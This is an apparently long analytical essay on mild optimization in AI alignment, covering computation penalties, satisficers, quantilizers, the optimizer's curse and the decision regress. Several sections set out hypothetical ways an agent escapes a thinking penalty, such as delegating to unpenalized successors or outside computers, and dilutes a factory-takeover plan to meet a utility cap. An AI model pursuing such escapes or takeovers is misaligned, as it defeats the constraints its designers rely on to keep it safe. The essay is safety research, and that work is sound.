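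Each ticket represents a plan, and buying a ticket represents thinking of a plan and evaluating it. The player maximizes her expected payoff throughout, yet she satisfices, and the ticket price determines her threshold. The mathematics is standard in optimal stopping theory. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the same threshold for someone selling a house to a series of bidders, and shows that it doesn't matter whether the seller can go back to an earlier bid. The threshold also equals the player's average payoff minus what she spends on tickets.

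| Price of a ticket (c) | Stop when the best ticket reaches | Average number of tickets | Average value of the ticket cashed in | Selection strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 9.0 |

The selection strengths can be derived by comparing the player to a quantilizer. A player with a threshold of 0.8 ends up with a ticket that is equally likely to be any number between 0.8 and 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would give the same result if its base distribution were the numbers on single tickets. A player who faces price c acts like a quantilizer with q = √(2c). The quantilizer's guarantee also applies to the player, so at a price of 0.02 the expected harm is at most 5 times what it would be if the agent carried out a plan at random.

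This result supports the view as strongly as any result could, because the agent gets the same guarantee as one designed to be mild, even though nobody told it to be. However, the guarantee assumes that the agent draws its plans at random. An agent that could focus its thinking on the most promising plans might find a one-in-500 plan after far fewer than 500 attempts.

The table also shows that the agent becomes less mild as the price of thinking falls, with each fourfold fall adding one bit of selection strength. If that price is just the agent's electricity bill, cheaper computing has this effect. A fixed penalty in the utility function would not fall with the price of electricity, but if the penalty applied to each operation, an algorithm that evaluated plans with fewer operations would also make the agent less mild.

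Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the ticket price, in that the player buys more tickets before stopping. Suppose the machine pays up to $1 and tickets cost 2 cents. The player stops at 80 cents, after about five tickets. If the machine pays up to $10,000 and tickets still cost 2 cents, she stops at $9,980, after spending about $10 on 500 tickets. A penalty that keeps an agent mild when it paints a car could therefore be far too small when the same agent manages a factory, where mildness matters more.

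Selection strength also depends on how good the best plans can be. The ticket machine has a top prize, so further searching soon gains little. Suppose instead that payoffs have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution, where larger values are steadily rarer, with the same average of 0.5. The textbook's general rule is to stop when the expected gain from another draw equals its price. Under this distribution, a player facing price c accepts a fraction 2c of tickets. At a price of 0.02 she buys 25 on average, which gives 4.6 bits. At 0.000002 she buys 250,000, which gives 17.9 bits. The selection strength is exactly twice that of the original machine at every price.

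A cap on utility and a penalty on computation therefore work better together than separately. The pink-car agent's utility is capped at 1, but the cap alone doesn't stop it from trying to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If each computation reduces its utility by 0.001, the agent ignores that improvement, which is worth only 0.0009. An agent that holds a plan with a 0.97 chance of success can gain at most 0.03 from further computation, so by Hay and colleagues' bound, the best metalevel policy runs at most 30 more computations on average. This holds even if the agent chooses its computations well. But the bound limits only how much the agent computes, and 30 computations might be enough to find a harmful plan.

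### Charging an agent for its thinking

Kinniment doesn't think anyone can yet write down a perfect thinking penalty. The closest practical substitute is a penalty on computation, either the amount the agent uses to choose between actions or the total. Developers can already train neural networks with such a penalty. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, one of the network's outputs sets the probability that it will keep computing, and training penalizes it for taking longer. Developers can similarly penalize current language models for long chains of reasoning.

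*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* proposes a related penalty on computation, applied during training to discourage deceptive programs, which behave well in training and pursue their own objectives later. There the training process selects against extra computation, whereas in Kinniment's proposal the agent itself counts computation as a loss and so has a reason to limit it in every decision.

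People and animals also limit how much they think. Kinniment cites research in which people satisficed when choosing from a set of options, and experiments in which people were willing to trade mental effort against physical pain. Being cleverer would presumably always help an animal survive if it took no extra energy, but brains use a lot of energy. This makes it plausible that the effort and energy thinking takes affect how much a mind searches. It is weaker evidence about safety, since people who limit their thinking still sometimes pursue extreme goals.

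A penalty on thinking might lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly hard puzzles in a fixed period. Once it is confident about the puzzles it can solve, further checking lowers its utility, so its best option is to compute as little as possible, which could mean shutting down. An agent told to paint a car pink would likewise have a reason to stop once the paint was dry. But if the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, the agent's best option is to give up at the start.

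Kinniment also suggests that this kind of mildness may be reflectively stable. Arbital notes that an ordinary satisficer is not, because it may be willing to build a maximizer. An agent with a thinking penalty is already an expected utility maximizer and settles for good enough only because that maximizes its utility, so it has no general reason to change its decision procedure. But one reader of the post pointed out that if the penalty covers only the agent's own thinking, the agent loses nothing by building a copy of itself without the penalty and letting the copy think without limit. The stability therefore depends on whether the penalty covers successors.

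### A penalty that partly protects itself

Kinniment expects any penalty that people can write to have loopholes, and expects those loopholes to be among the agent's most attractive options. She argues that even a flawed penalty makes the agent less likely to use them. Until the agent escapes the penalty, thinking still lowers its utility, so it tends to carry out the first good enough plan it finds. If most good enough plans are harmless, it will probably choose a harmless one.

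The ticket machine example illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is an escape, such as moving the agent's thinking to a computer that the penalty doesn't cover, and that escapes score higher than every other plan. At a price of 0.02, the agent accepts the top 20 percent of plans, or 200 in every 1,000. Only one of those is an escape, so the agent chooses it 0.5 percent of the time. At a price of 0.0002, the agent accepts 20 plans in 1,000, and the chance of an escape rises to 5 percent. At 0.000002, it accepts two, and the chance is 50 percent. An agent with no penalty on thinking would keep looking until it found an escape.

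This is an advantage over most safety measures, which an agent has every reason to get around with its full ability. But the argument assumes that the agent considers one step at a time. With tickets at 0.02, the agent earns an average of 0.8 per step after paying for its thinking. If it could think for free it would earn almost 1, so an escape is worth about 0.2 per remaining step, or 20 with 100 steps left. Each new plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an escape, so looking for one is worth 20/1,000 = 0.02 per plan, the same as the ticket price. An agent that knows these figures and has more than about 100 steps left would do best to keep searching until it found an escape. The protection is therefore most convincing for agents that have short tasks or don't know that escapes exist.

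### Escapes and sudden reversion

Kinniment worries most that an agent could escape the penalty by delegating its thinking to another program, building a successor or renting computers elsewhere. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover the thinking of everything the agent sets in motion, without also covering all the thinking that humans do from then on. If the pink-car agent hires a painter, it is unclear whether the agent should lose utility when the painter wonders which primer to use. Penalizing elapsed time would help only partly, because a delegate with more hardware can do more thinking in the same time. Another reader suggested penalizing the use of negentropy, a physical resource that computing uses up wherever it takes place. That penalty would also apply to activities other than thinking, such as running the painter's spray gun.

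That leads to a second objection, that nobody knows how to separate deliberation from execution. A real penalty would probably apply to all of an agent's computing, including what it needs to carry out its plan, and so would change which plans the agent prefers as well as how hard it searches. The pink-car agent might skip checking that it had the right customer's car, because checking uses computing too. Simple plans are not necessarily bad, but a designer could not adjust mildness without also changing the agent's preferences among plans. Kinniment suggests building systems in which every plan takes little computing to carry out, or about the same amount. Even then the agent would favor simple plans, because they are easier to think about.

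The third objection is that one full escape from the penalty is enough to make the agent go back to maximizing at the next step, since it was mild only because thinking lowered its utility. This risk builds up over time. If the chance of escape is 1 percent at each step, the chance that the agent has reverted after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To keep the total risk over 100 steps below 1 percent, the chance at each step would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Kinniment concludes that a designer would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional method of keeping the agent mild.

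Partial escapes could make the change more abrupt. Suppose the agent in the ticket example, which starts with a penalty of 0.02 and a 0.5 percent chance of escape per step, finds a way to avoid the penalty on 99 percent of its thinking. Its effective penalty falls to 0.0002. It now searches ten times as many plans before each action, and its chance of choosing another escape rises to 5 percent per step. A second escape of the same size would raise that to 50 percent. Kinniment warns that such a feedback loop could cause sharp, hard-to-predict changes in behavior when a designer adjusts the penalty or when the agent comes to expect larger rewards. She doesn't expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents reliably mild, though she is weakly to moderately positive about the research direction.

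## The view that maximizing over thoughts restores strong optimization

A penalty on thinking limits how much an agent computes, but even a short search can end in an extreme plan if the agent directs it well. Some alignment researchers therefore doubt that an agent can stay mild while it maximizes over what to think about. A mild rule for choosing actions may permit this maximizing. Choosing among lines of thought also selects among plans, and a mildness guarantee may not account for that selection. The more lines of thought an agent searches, the more likely it is to find one that makes a bad plan look good.

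### What a threshold permits

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the paint-factory scheme, with its 0.9999 chance of a pink car, so the threshold does not restrain a metalevel that looks for such schemes. Arbital argues that an agent's thinking and surroundings are full of opportunities for extra optimization, and that any extra optimization that gets the job done will meet the threshold. A designer could remove these opportunities by building every step of the agent's thinking from fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and by preventing the agent from setting up any outside computation more complicated than a pocket calculator. An agent this restricted seems unlikely to do much useful work.

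Building a successor is the most worrying way for strong optimization to return. Arbital compares it to a very clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do a job because that is easier than doing the job themselves. The person hasn't tried hard, so a measure of mildness based only on their own effort would count this as mild.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, turned this into a general argument. At every decision a maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So, judged by the satisficer's own utility function U,

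expected U if a maximizer of U exists ≥ expected U if a satisficer of U exists

If a satisficer could reach its threshold through some complicated strategy, it could also do so by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting its new self work out the strategy. For an agent that can easily change its own code, the rewrite may be simpler. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximizers. The argument also ignores the resources that maximizing uses, so it holds only for a maximizer that can tell when to stop thinking.

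The word "want" in his title is too strong for most cases. As several readers pointed out, a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. One of them, who posted as BruceyB, then found a case where the satisficer has to change to meet its threshold. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, and she appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, she therefore expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally would meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

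The example depends on Sally judging each offer separately. A satisficer that chose one strategy for the whole show could pick "turn down the first prize" and leave its code alone, but on this show it would act exactly as a maximizer does. Thinking is also a series of choices, so an agent that knows it will stop at the first adequate idea may predict that it will fall short overall and adopt a more demanding rule for its thinking before it starts.

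Another reader objected that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. Armstrong answered that this only describes a maximizer with capped utility, which doesn't need to become a maximizer because it already is one. The same agent guards the garage and stockpiles spare cars.

Arbital treats this as part of an open question it calls the other-izer problem, which is to find a rule that an agent with limited computing power could follow and would also pass on to its successors. Maximizing isn't realistic for such an agent, because it can't work out the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing is realistic, but a satisficer may build a successor that follows a different rule. A "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility, has the same weakness, since the improvement it finds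 may be to become a maximizer. For mild agents, according to Arbital, the rule would ideally include an adjustable setting for how hard the agent tries.

### Adding an upper limit

The best reply to the permission argument came from Armstrong himself. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. If the car painter's limits were 0.90 and 0.95, turning itself into a maximizer would raise its expected utility to 0.9999, which is above the upper limit.

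A second post from the same year, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, generalizes the design to any agent that maximizes f(E(U)), where E(U) is its expected utility and f rises over some ranges and falls over others. For an ordinary satisficer, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and stays there, so whatever a maximizer would choose is acceptable. The function can rule out a maximizer only if it falls again at some higher expected utility.

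Agents of this kind can behave in ways that no expected utility maximizer would. In the post's example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. Suppose it plans to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, but they give an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. Of the eight possible fixed plans, the six that rank the actions consistently all have averages outside the range. No expected utility maximizer would accept the circular plans and reject those six.

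So some non-maximizers have a reason not to become maximizers, but only under narrow conditions, since the upper limit has to lie below what a maximizer would achieve. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* shows this with an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it chooses. Always taking the higher number gives 2/3 on average, so an agent whose limits lie just either side of 2/3 should maximize. If the limits lie just either side of 1/2, choosing at random will do. Another policy in the post, taking the higher number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise choosing at random, matches no natural form of maximizing. The post gives this policy's average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48, because the higher of two numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6, not 1/3. The example still works if the limits are moved to match.

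Certainty weakens the result in another way, because an agent that knows exactly what each policy will produce can turn itself into a maximizer of a different utility function, one that equals 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. The upper limit then rules out maximizing U but still allows the agent to maximize this other function.

The most serious weakness is that the agent can dilute an extreme plan. The car painter could take over the paint factories with probability 0.93 and otherwise do nothing. Its expected utility would be 0.93 × 0.9999, or about 0.93, which is within the limits. Even a 95 percent chance of takeover would comply. Reducing the upper limit to 0.1 would limit the chance of a takeover to about 10 percent, but the customer would then get a pink car at most one time in ten. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* identifies this mixture of an extreme policy with an inefficient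 one as the design's failure mode, and a reply below it concedes that the agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. Another reply calls the design highly unstable. If the three actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would want to rewrite itself in advance, because it might later be left with only 0 and 4 and be unable to get above 4.

Because of its upper limit, a doubly bounded agent that can't rewrite itself first may also prefer to avoid free information. In the standard theory, free information never lowers the expected result, so an agent avoids thinking only because of the time and computation it takes. In the discussion's example, an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 does better not to watch a video that would settle the matter. The car painter, with its estimate at 0.93, would likewise have a reason not to ask whether the body shop is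 open. One reader suggested that such an agent might get its expected utility to the right level and then shut itself down, so that no new information could change that level.

None of this stops the agent from maximizing over its thoughts, since it can search as hard as it likes for an extreme plan and then dilute it. The 2017 posts refute the claim that every agent able to modify itself becomes a maximizer, but not the permission argument's weaker claim that a mild rule permits maximizing.

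### Selection that moves up a level

A quantilizer is harder to criticize in this way, because it picks at random and so can't settle on a maximizing successor just because one would be good enough. But its guarantee rests on the factor 1/q, which accounts only for selection from a given base distribution, and an agent that chooses what to think about is also choosing that distribution.

Suppose the car painter has 1,024 plan generators. Each is a line of thought that produces random plans about one topic, such as body shops, spray guns or paint factories. Without selection, the agent would pick a generator uniformly at random and carry out whatever plan it produced. The resulting distribution of plans is the base mixture. Now suppose the metalevel picks the generator it rates best, and a quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of that generator's plans.

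Write M(x) for the probability of some plan x under the base mixture, G(x) for its probability under the chosen generator, and P(x) for the probability that the agent ends up carrying it out. Then

P(x) ≤ 10 × G(x)

G(x) ≤ 1,024 × M(x)

P(x) ≤ 10 × 1,024 × M(x) = 10,240 × M(x)

The first line is the quantilizer's usual guarantee for q = 0.1. The second holds because the chosen generator makes up 1/1,024 of the mixture, so M(x) is at least G(x)/1,024. The selection strength is therefore up to 13.3 bits, with 3.3 from the quantilizer and 10 from the metalevel, which a designer who looked only at q would miss.

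If a plan from the base mixture has an expected harm of 0.00001, a quantilizer that drew on the whole mixture could raise this to at most 0.0001. If the metalevel chooses the generator, the upper bound is 10,240 × 0.00001, or about 0.1. When harm means the probability of a disaster, the bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in ten. With 10,000 generators the bound would be 1, which is worthless as a guarantee because no probability exceeds 1.

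The agent reaches this ceiling only in the worst case, where one generator produces all the harmful plans, the metalevel chooses that generator, and the harmful plans fall in its top tenth. They then make up about 1 percent of that generator's output and about 10 percent of the plans the quantilizer chooses from. If several generators each produce an equal share of the harmful plans, the ceiling is lower.

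| Generators that share the harmful plans | Expected harm of a random plan from one of them | Ceiling if the metalevel picks one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all of them) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 128 | 0.00008 | 0.0008 |
| 32 | 0.00032 | 0.0032 |
| 8 | 0.00128 | 0.0128 |
| 1 | 0.01024 | 0.1024 |

The expected harm also depends on why the metalevel picks a particular generator. If it chooses by something unrelated to harm, such as speed, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking a single bad generator, and the overall expected harm is again at most 0.0001. The expected harm can approach the ceiling when the same features make a generator both attractive and harmful. This is a realistic worry because the metalevel uses the same utility as the object level, so an instruction that leaves out the paint factories also makes the factory generator look good to the metalevel.

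A defender of quantilizers can reasonably reply that the guarantee still holds relative to whichever generator the agent ends up using. If each of the 1,024 generators has an expected harm of at most 0.00001 by itself, the ceiling stays at 0.0001 whichever one the metalevel picks. The designer therefore has to check the worst generator, not the average one. This may be manageable if the generators are 1,024 ways of imitating a human painter, but it is much harder if the agent can invent new lines of thought.

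Limits on computation also lower the ceiling. If the agent has to try a generator to find out how good it is, and can try only eight chosen at random, each generator has at most an 8 in 1,024 chance of being used. The factor is then at most 10 × 8 = 80, and the ceiling is 0.0008. But an agent that has learned from experience which lines of thought are useful, as the metalevel policies of Callaway and colleagues did, can use the best generator without trying the others.

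Selection at the metalevel gives the designer no advantage. *When to use quantilization* reports a result of Jessica Taylor's that, for any limit on how much a plan's probability can rise, no procedure achieves a higher expected utility than quantilizing. An agent that took the top 1 in 10,240 plans from the whole mixture would therefore score at least as well as the two-level agent under the same worst-case guarantee, and the designer could see how strict the selection was.

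### Thoughts that flatter a plan

So far the agent has judged its plans correctly by its own standards, but when its estimates contain errors, a wide search makes those errors worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the chosen option is overestimated on average.

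The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats their simplest illustration. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. That average rises to about 1.5 with 10 such options, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, though by less than the original paper reported. In a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three units apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. The curse is therefore strongest when many options are about equally good, as they are for an agent choosing among hundreds of adequate ways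 to paint a car.

Lines of thought also produce estimates. An agent can evaluate one plan in many ways, each with its own error, and if it keeps the most favorable result, it is reasoning toward a conclusion it likes, as people do. If the errors are normally distributed, the damage grows slowly with the number of lines of thought, but mistakes in reasoning can be rare and enormous. Suppose one line of thought in 1,000 contains a mistake that makes a worthless plan look perfect. The chance of encountering such a mistake is 0.3 percent for an agent that follows three lines of thought and 63 percent for one that follows 1,000. An agent that encounters it and maximizes will carry out the worthless plan. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the danger goes beyond accidental mistakes, because some elements of a large enough search space are bound to implement adversarial strategies. They add that adversaries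 produced by a system's own optimization won't appear until that optimization is powerful, so tests on a weaker version wouldn't reveal them.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which is to adjust each estimate to allow for its likely error. For example, if the true values of the options and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, the decision maker should move each estimate halfway back toward the average. The chosen option then no longer falls short of its estimate on average. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a coauthor of a similar paper published a year later, both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a standard way of adjusting estimates for a group of options together. The remedy works if the decision maker knows how large the errors are. If an agent underestimates its errors about some strange kind of plan, it will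 discount those plans too little, and a wide search will tend to find them.

In principle, an agent with coherent beliefs can't deliberately choose thoughts that will inflate its estimate of a plan. If it knew that a line of thought would raise its estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, it should either believe 0.9 already or disregard the result. The discussion under *Agents that don’t become maximisers* makes this point about gathering evidence, and adds that an agent can still look for evidence likely to change its estimate a lot in either direction. Real agents are less coherent. If training rewards a metalevel policy whenever the final plan gets a high estimate, the policy can come to favor thoughts that inflate the estimate without the agent ever believing that they do.

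### Turner's reply

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking has good reason to avoid thoughts that would fool it. In his view, control over what to think about helps protect the agent against the optimizer's curse.

He compares two imaginary children. One cares about getting high marks from his mother for hard work and good behavior, and the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he learns the flaws in his mother's judgment. She likes the gym teacher, so he gets a better mark by spending time near the gym teacher. Eventually he may find some bizarre act that earns an absurdly high mark. The second child has no reason to try these tricks, because they don't involve any hard work.

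Turner then applies this to an AI system that wants to make diamonds. It could search every possible plan for the one it estimates would make the most diamonds, or it could spend the time improving its methods of making them. It can foresee that the exhaustive search would turn up plans that exploit errors in its estimates, including some that involve imagining a hostile mind persuasive enough to win it over. Being fooled by such a plan wouldn't produce diamonds, so it improves its methods instead. Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, put the idea more briefly. An agent that knows its ratings contain errors will give a low rating to the plan "do whatever I rate highest out of a vast number of plans".

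Turner thinks people already plan this way. Someone choosing among three research directions may undervalue one because she was in a bad mood when she considered it, but she doesn't search for the thought that would mislead her most. In his rough design, a planner starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts the first that increases the predicted number of diamonds.

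The argument requires the agent to care about the real result and to know roughly how unreliable its search is. Suppose the car painter can either consider 20 ordinary plans, the best of which really has a 0.96 chance of success, or search a million plans and find one that appears to have a 0.9999 chance. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the plan found by the wide search is a mistake and worth nothing, it values the wide search at about 0.7 and chooses the narrow one. A metalevel that valued lines of thought by how good the final plan looks would choose the wide search. So would an agent that cared about the real result but put the chance of a mistake at 1 percent when the truth was 30 percent, because it would value the wide search at about 0.99.

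### The critics

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked what distinguishes Turner's planner from the designs he rejects. The planner proposes changes to a plan and keeps those that its own evaluation scores higher, which looks like ordinary optimization against an evaluator. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about how to define the difference, but he pointed to training. A system rewarded for diamonds in training will tend to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high marks will tend to think of plans for getting them, including ways to trick the marker. Shah replied that the argument must then be about how developers train the system, whereas Turner had mostly written about how its motives are arranged afterwards. Shah's reply seems right. If Turner's agent is safe, that is partly because the worst ideas rarely occur to it, and its ability to reflect doesn't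 explain why they don't.

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, offered humans as counterevidence. People think about what to think about, yet they still fall for cults and crazy ideologies, some of which began with sincere attempts to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and would encounter as many dangerous ones. Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people trying to persuade the victim, but said the example of religions had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had supposed. Neither had a way to estimate how common such thoughts are, and the strength of Turner's reply depends heavily on that number.

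Other criticism concerned whose concept determines what counts as an error. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a programmer's idea of a diamond may differ from the one the AI system has learned. If the system exploits the difference, the programmer sees it as taking advantage of an error, but by the system's own concept it has found a clever way to make diamonds. Shah gave the example of a system that could run its diamond factories more efficiently by allowing some impurities. It must decide how impure a diamond can be, and a looser standard benefits it, so its search for efficiency is in effect also a search for weak points in its concept of a diamond. A defender of Turner's view answered that a system set on making diamonds would notice this threat and look for improvements that were not in doubt. Turner replied to this kind of objection that a system with the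 wrong values may well do harm, but that this is a different problem from the optimizer's curse.

This problem is different, but it matters more for mild optimization. The paint-factory scheme really has a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car. The agent has made no mistake by its own standards, so no amount of careful reflection will give it a reason to avoid thinking about paint factories. Under Turner's argument, an agent avoids fooling itself, but that protects the people around it only if the agent already cares about roughly what they care about. Designers want mildness because they can't be sure of that.

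Even an agent with good values has to decide which thoughts to trust by predicting which lines of thought would mislead it, without following them far enough to be misled. These predictions contain errors too. If the agent compares 1,000 lines of thought and follows the one with the best forecast, the optimizer's curse applies to the forecasts. The agent could check them, but checking is more thinking, and it would have to decide how much of that to do.

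## The infinite regress of deciding how to decide

Deciding how much to check one's own thinking leads to a regress of choices about how to choose. Philosophers, statisticians and economists encountered this regress long before alignment researchers did.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. Icard quotes Ryle's example of a hero working out how to act in *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014). Ryle concluded that the view was absurd, because the hero would first have to work out how best to work that out, and so on without end.

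In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, suspected that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so the theory requires her to bet on the right one, even if working it out would cost more than the prize. Savage doubted that the theory could allow for the cost of such calculation without paradox. Ian Hacking replied in the same journal issue, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, that it could.

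Economists came to the regress through theories of the firm. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) credits Sidney Winter with being the first to touch on it in discussions of bounded rationality, when he wrote in 1975 about optimization that takes account of its own cost. Mongin and Bernard Walliser put the problem in mathematical form in 1988, and Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) offered a solution of a kind.

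### The argument and its premises

The regress can be written as an argument with five premises.

1. A choice is rational only if the agent makes it by a method that it has rationally chosen.
2. Choosing a method is itself a choice, so premise 1 applies to it too, and the series of choices has no end.
3. A choice at any level can change the right answer at the level below, so the agent can't skip it.
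4. Every choice, however high its level, uses a significant amount of time or other resources.
5. The agent itself has to make all these choices before it acts.

Therefore, no agent with limited resources can choose rationally.

The main replies deny different premises.

| Reply | Premise denied |
|---|---|
| Intelligent action doesn't need intelligent planning beforehand (Ryle) | 1 |
| The series can end at a level the agent doesn't reason about | 1 |
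| In some cases, the answer stops changing after a certain level (Mongin) | 3 |
| The highest-level choices take too little effort to matter (Hacking) | 4 |
| Only someone modeling the agent has to consider the whole series (Lipman) | 5 |

Writers on the regress have drawn different conclusions from it, which need different kinds of evidence. One is that optimal thinking is impossible. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", leans toward this view. It questions whether "optimal" means anything for an analysis that one could always extend, and accepts a less than optimal choice at the highest level. Another is that optimal thinking is possible in principle but would take too much computation to be worth attempting.

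The remaining conclusion is that an agent has no justification for thinking the way it does. People do stop at some point, and the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) asks what would make it rational to stop there. An agent can lack an answer even if its method is fast and works well. Suppose the car painter always considers five plans and carries out the best. If it has to justify the number five, it can appeal to another unexamined rule or restart the regress. A designer may not mind this, because the painter still paints cars. But an agent that can rewrite itself might look for a justification, fail to find one and replace the rule.

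### Does the answer ever stop changing?

Mongin thinks Ryle was too quick to conclude that an endless regress is absurd. Game theorists often assume that every player knows the rules, knows that every other player knows them, and so on forever. Nobody considers this assumption absurd, and it can be defined without mentioning infinity. Mongin adds that Ryle's argument, if it worked, would count against satisficing as much as against optimizing, since a satisficer also has to settle on a method. He considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendations stop changing from some level on.

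He then describes a firm whose recommendations never stop changing. The firm chooses how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage it pays. It pays programmers the same wage to work out a production rule, and a rule with more distinct decisions takes more programming.

Suppose the wage may be $20 or $30 an hour, and the best output is 100 units at $20 and 60 units at $30. If the firm ignores the programmers' pay, its best rule is "produce 100 at $20 and 60 at $30". If it counts their pay, "always produce 100" is better when the wage is $20, because it gives the same output for less programming, and "always produce 60" is better when the wage is $30. So the firm needs a second rule that picks one of these simple rules according to the wage. But that second rule also contains two distinct decisions, so once the firm counts the work of programming it, a simpler one is better again,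 and the same thing happens at every level.

This example is weaker than it looks. If the simple rules all take the same amount of programming, a firm facing a $20 wage produces 100 units at every level of the series, and only the recommended rule keeps changing. Output could also change under other assumptions about the programmers' pay, and Mongin points out that nothing rules this out in general. He also says his result depends on the same wage affecting every level. He presents the regress as an argument that shifts the burden of proof to those who think optimizing is always rational, not as a proof of impossibility.

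Some defenders of optimization told Mongin that people reason to only a few levels, so the higher ones don't matter. He answers that an economist who relies on this must say whether the choices above those levels are optimal. If they aren't, the theory isn't really one of optimization, and if they are, the regress returns. Other defenders said that every decision rule leads to the same regress. Mongin disagrees, because a routine that optimizes up to some level and then keeps whatever rule it has settles immediately, although it may be very inefficient.

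### How expensive perfect metareasoning is

The standard theory of metareasoning mostly avoids the regress by not specifying what does the optimizing. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that work in the field usually describes the best solution and neglects how an agent, or evolution, would arrive at it. Subtracting a penalty for computation from an agent's utility doesn't make its problem simpler. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), it only replaces one problem of perfect rationality with another, which also takes computation to solve.

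In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues calculated how much harder the new problem can be. One of their examples is a Mars rover that has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The longer it plans, the better its decision, but planning uses power and leaves less time before the storm arrives. At each step the rover can run its planning program a little further or take the action that the program currently recommends.

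They proved that finding the best policy for this choice is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, meaning it takes at most some fixed power of the time planning takes. In the proof, they run the planning program to the end and record every internal state it passes through. They then treat each pairing of a world state with a program state as one state of a new planning problem, which standard methods can solve. If the world has 1,000 possible states and the program passes through a million, the new problem has up to a billion states.

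Computer scientists usually treat a polynomial increase as good news, but Lin and colleagues still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". They give three reasons:

- Metareasoning takes appreciably longer than planning, so the rover has to divide its time between the two. That is a further decision, and the series of such decisions gets more expensive at each level.
- Setting up the metalevel problem may require running the planning program to the end, and by then the rover has already solved the problem it was wondering whether to think about.
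- The proof assumes that the rover knows in advance how each step of planning will change the program's internal state. Without that knowledge it would have to learn from experience, which takes longer still.

Computation time also grows quickly when a polynomial increase repeats at each level. Suppose each level takes the square of the time of the level below. A plan that takes 1,000 steps would need a million steps of metareasoning, and finding the best way to do that metareasoning would take a trillion. Lin and colleagues turned to approximations that look one step ahead, like Russell and Wefald's, and these did best on problems where metareasoning could help most.

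The rover only chooses whether to keep thinking. An agent that also chooses what to think about can face a harder problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm studied three such choices and proved that each is at least NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many notoriously difficult problems, such as packing a knapsack with the most valuable items it can hold.

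In their first problem, an agent divides its computing time among several tasks. A newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't start with the best five-hour plan and add to it. This problem is NP-hard even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, but many programs need setup time before they improve anything.

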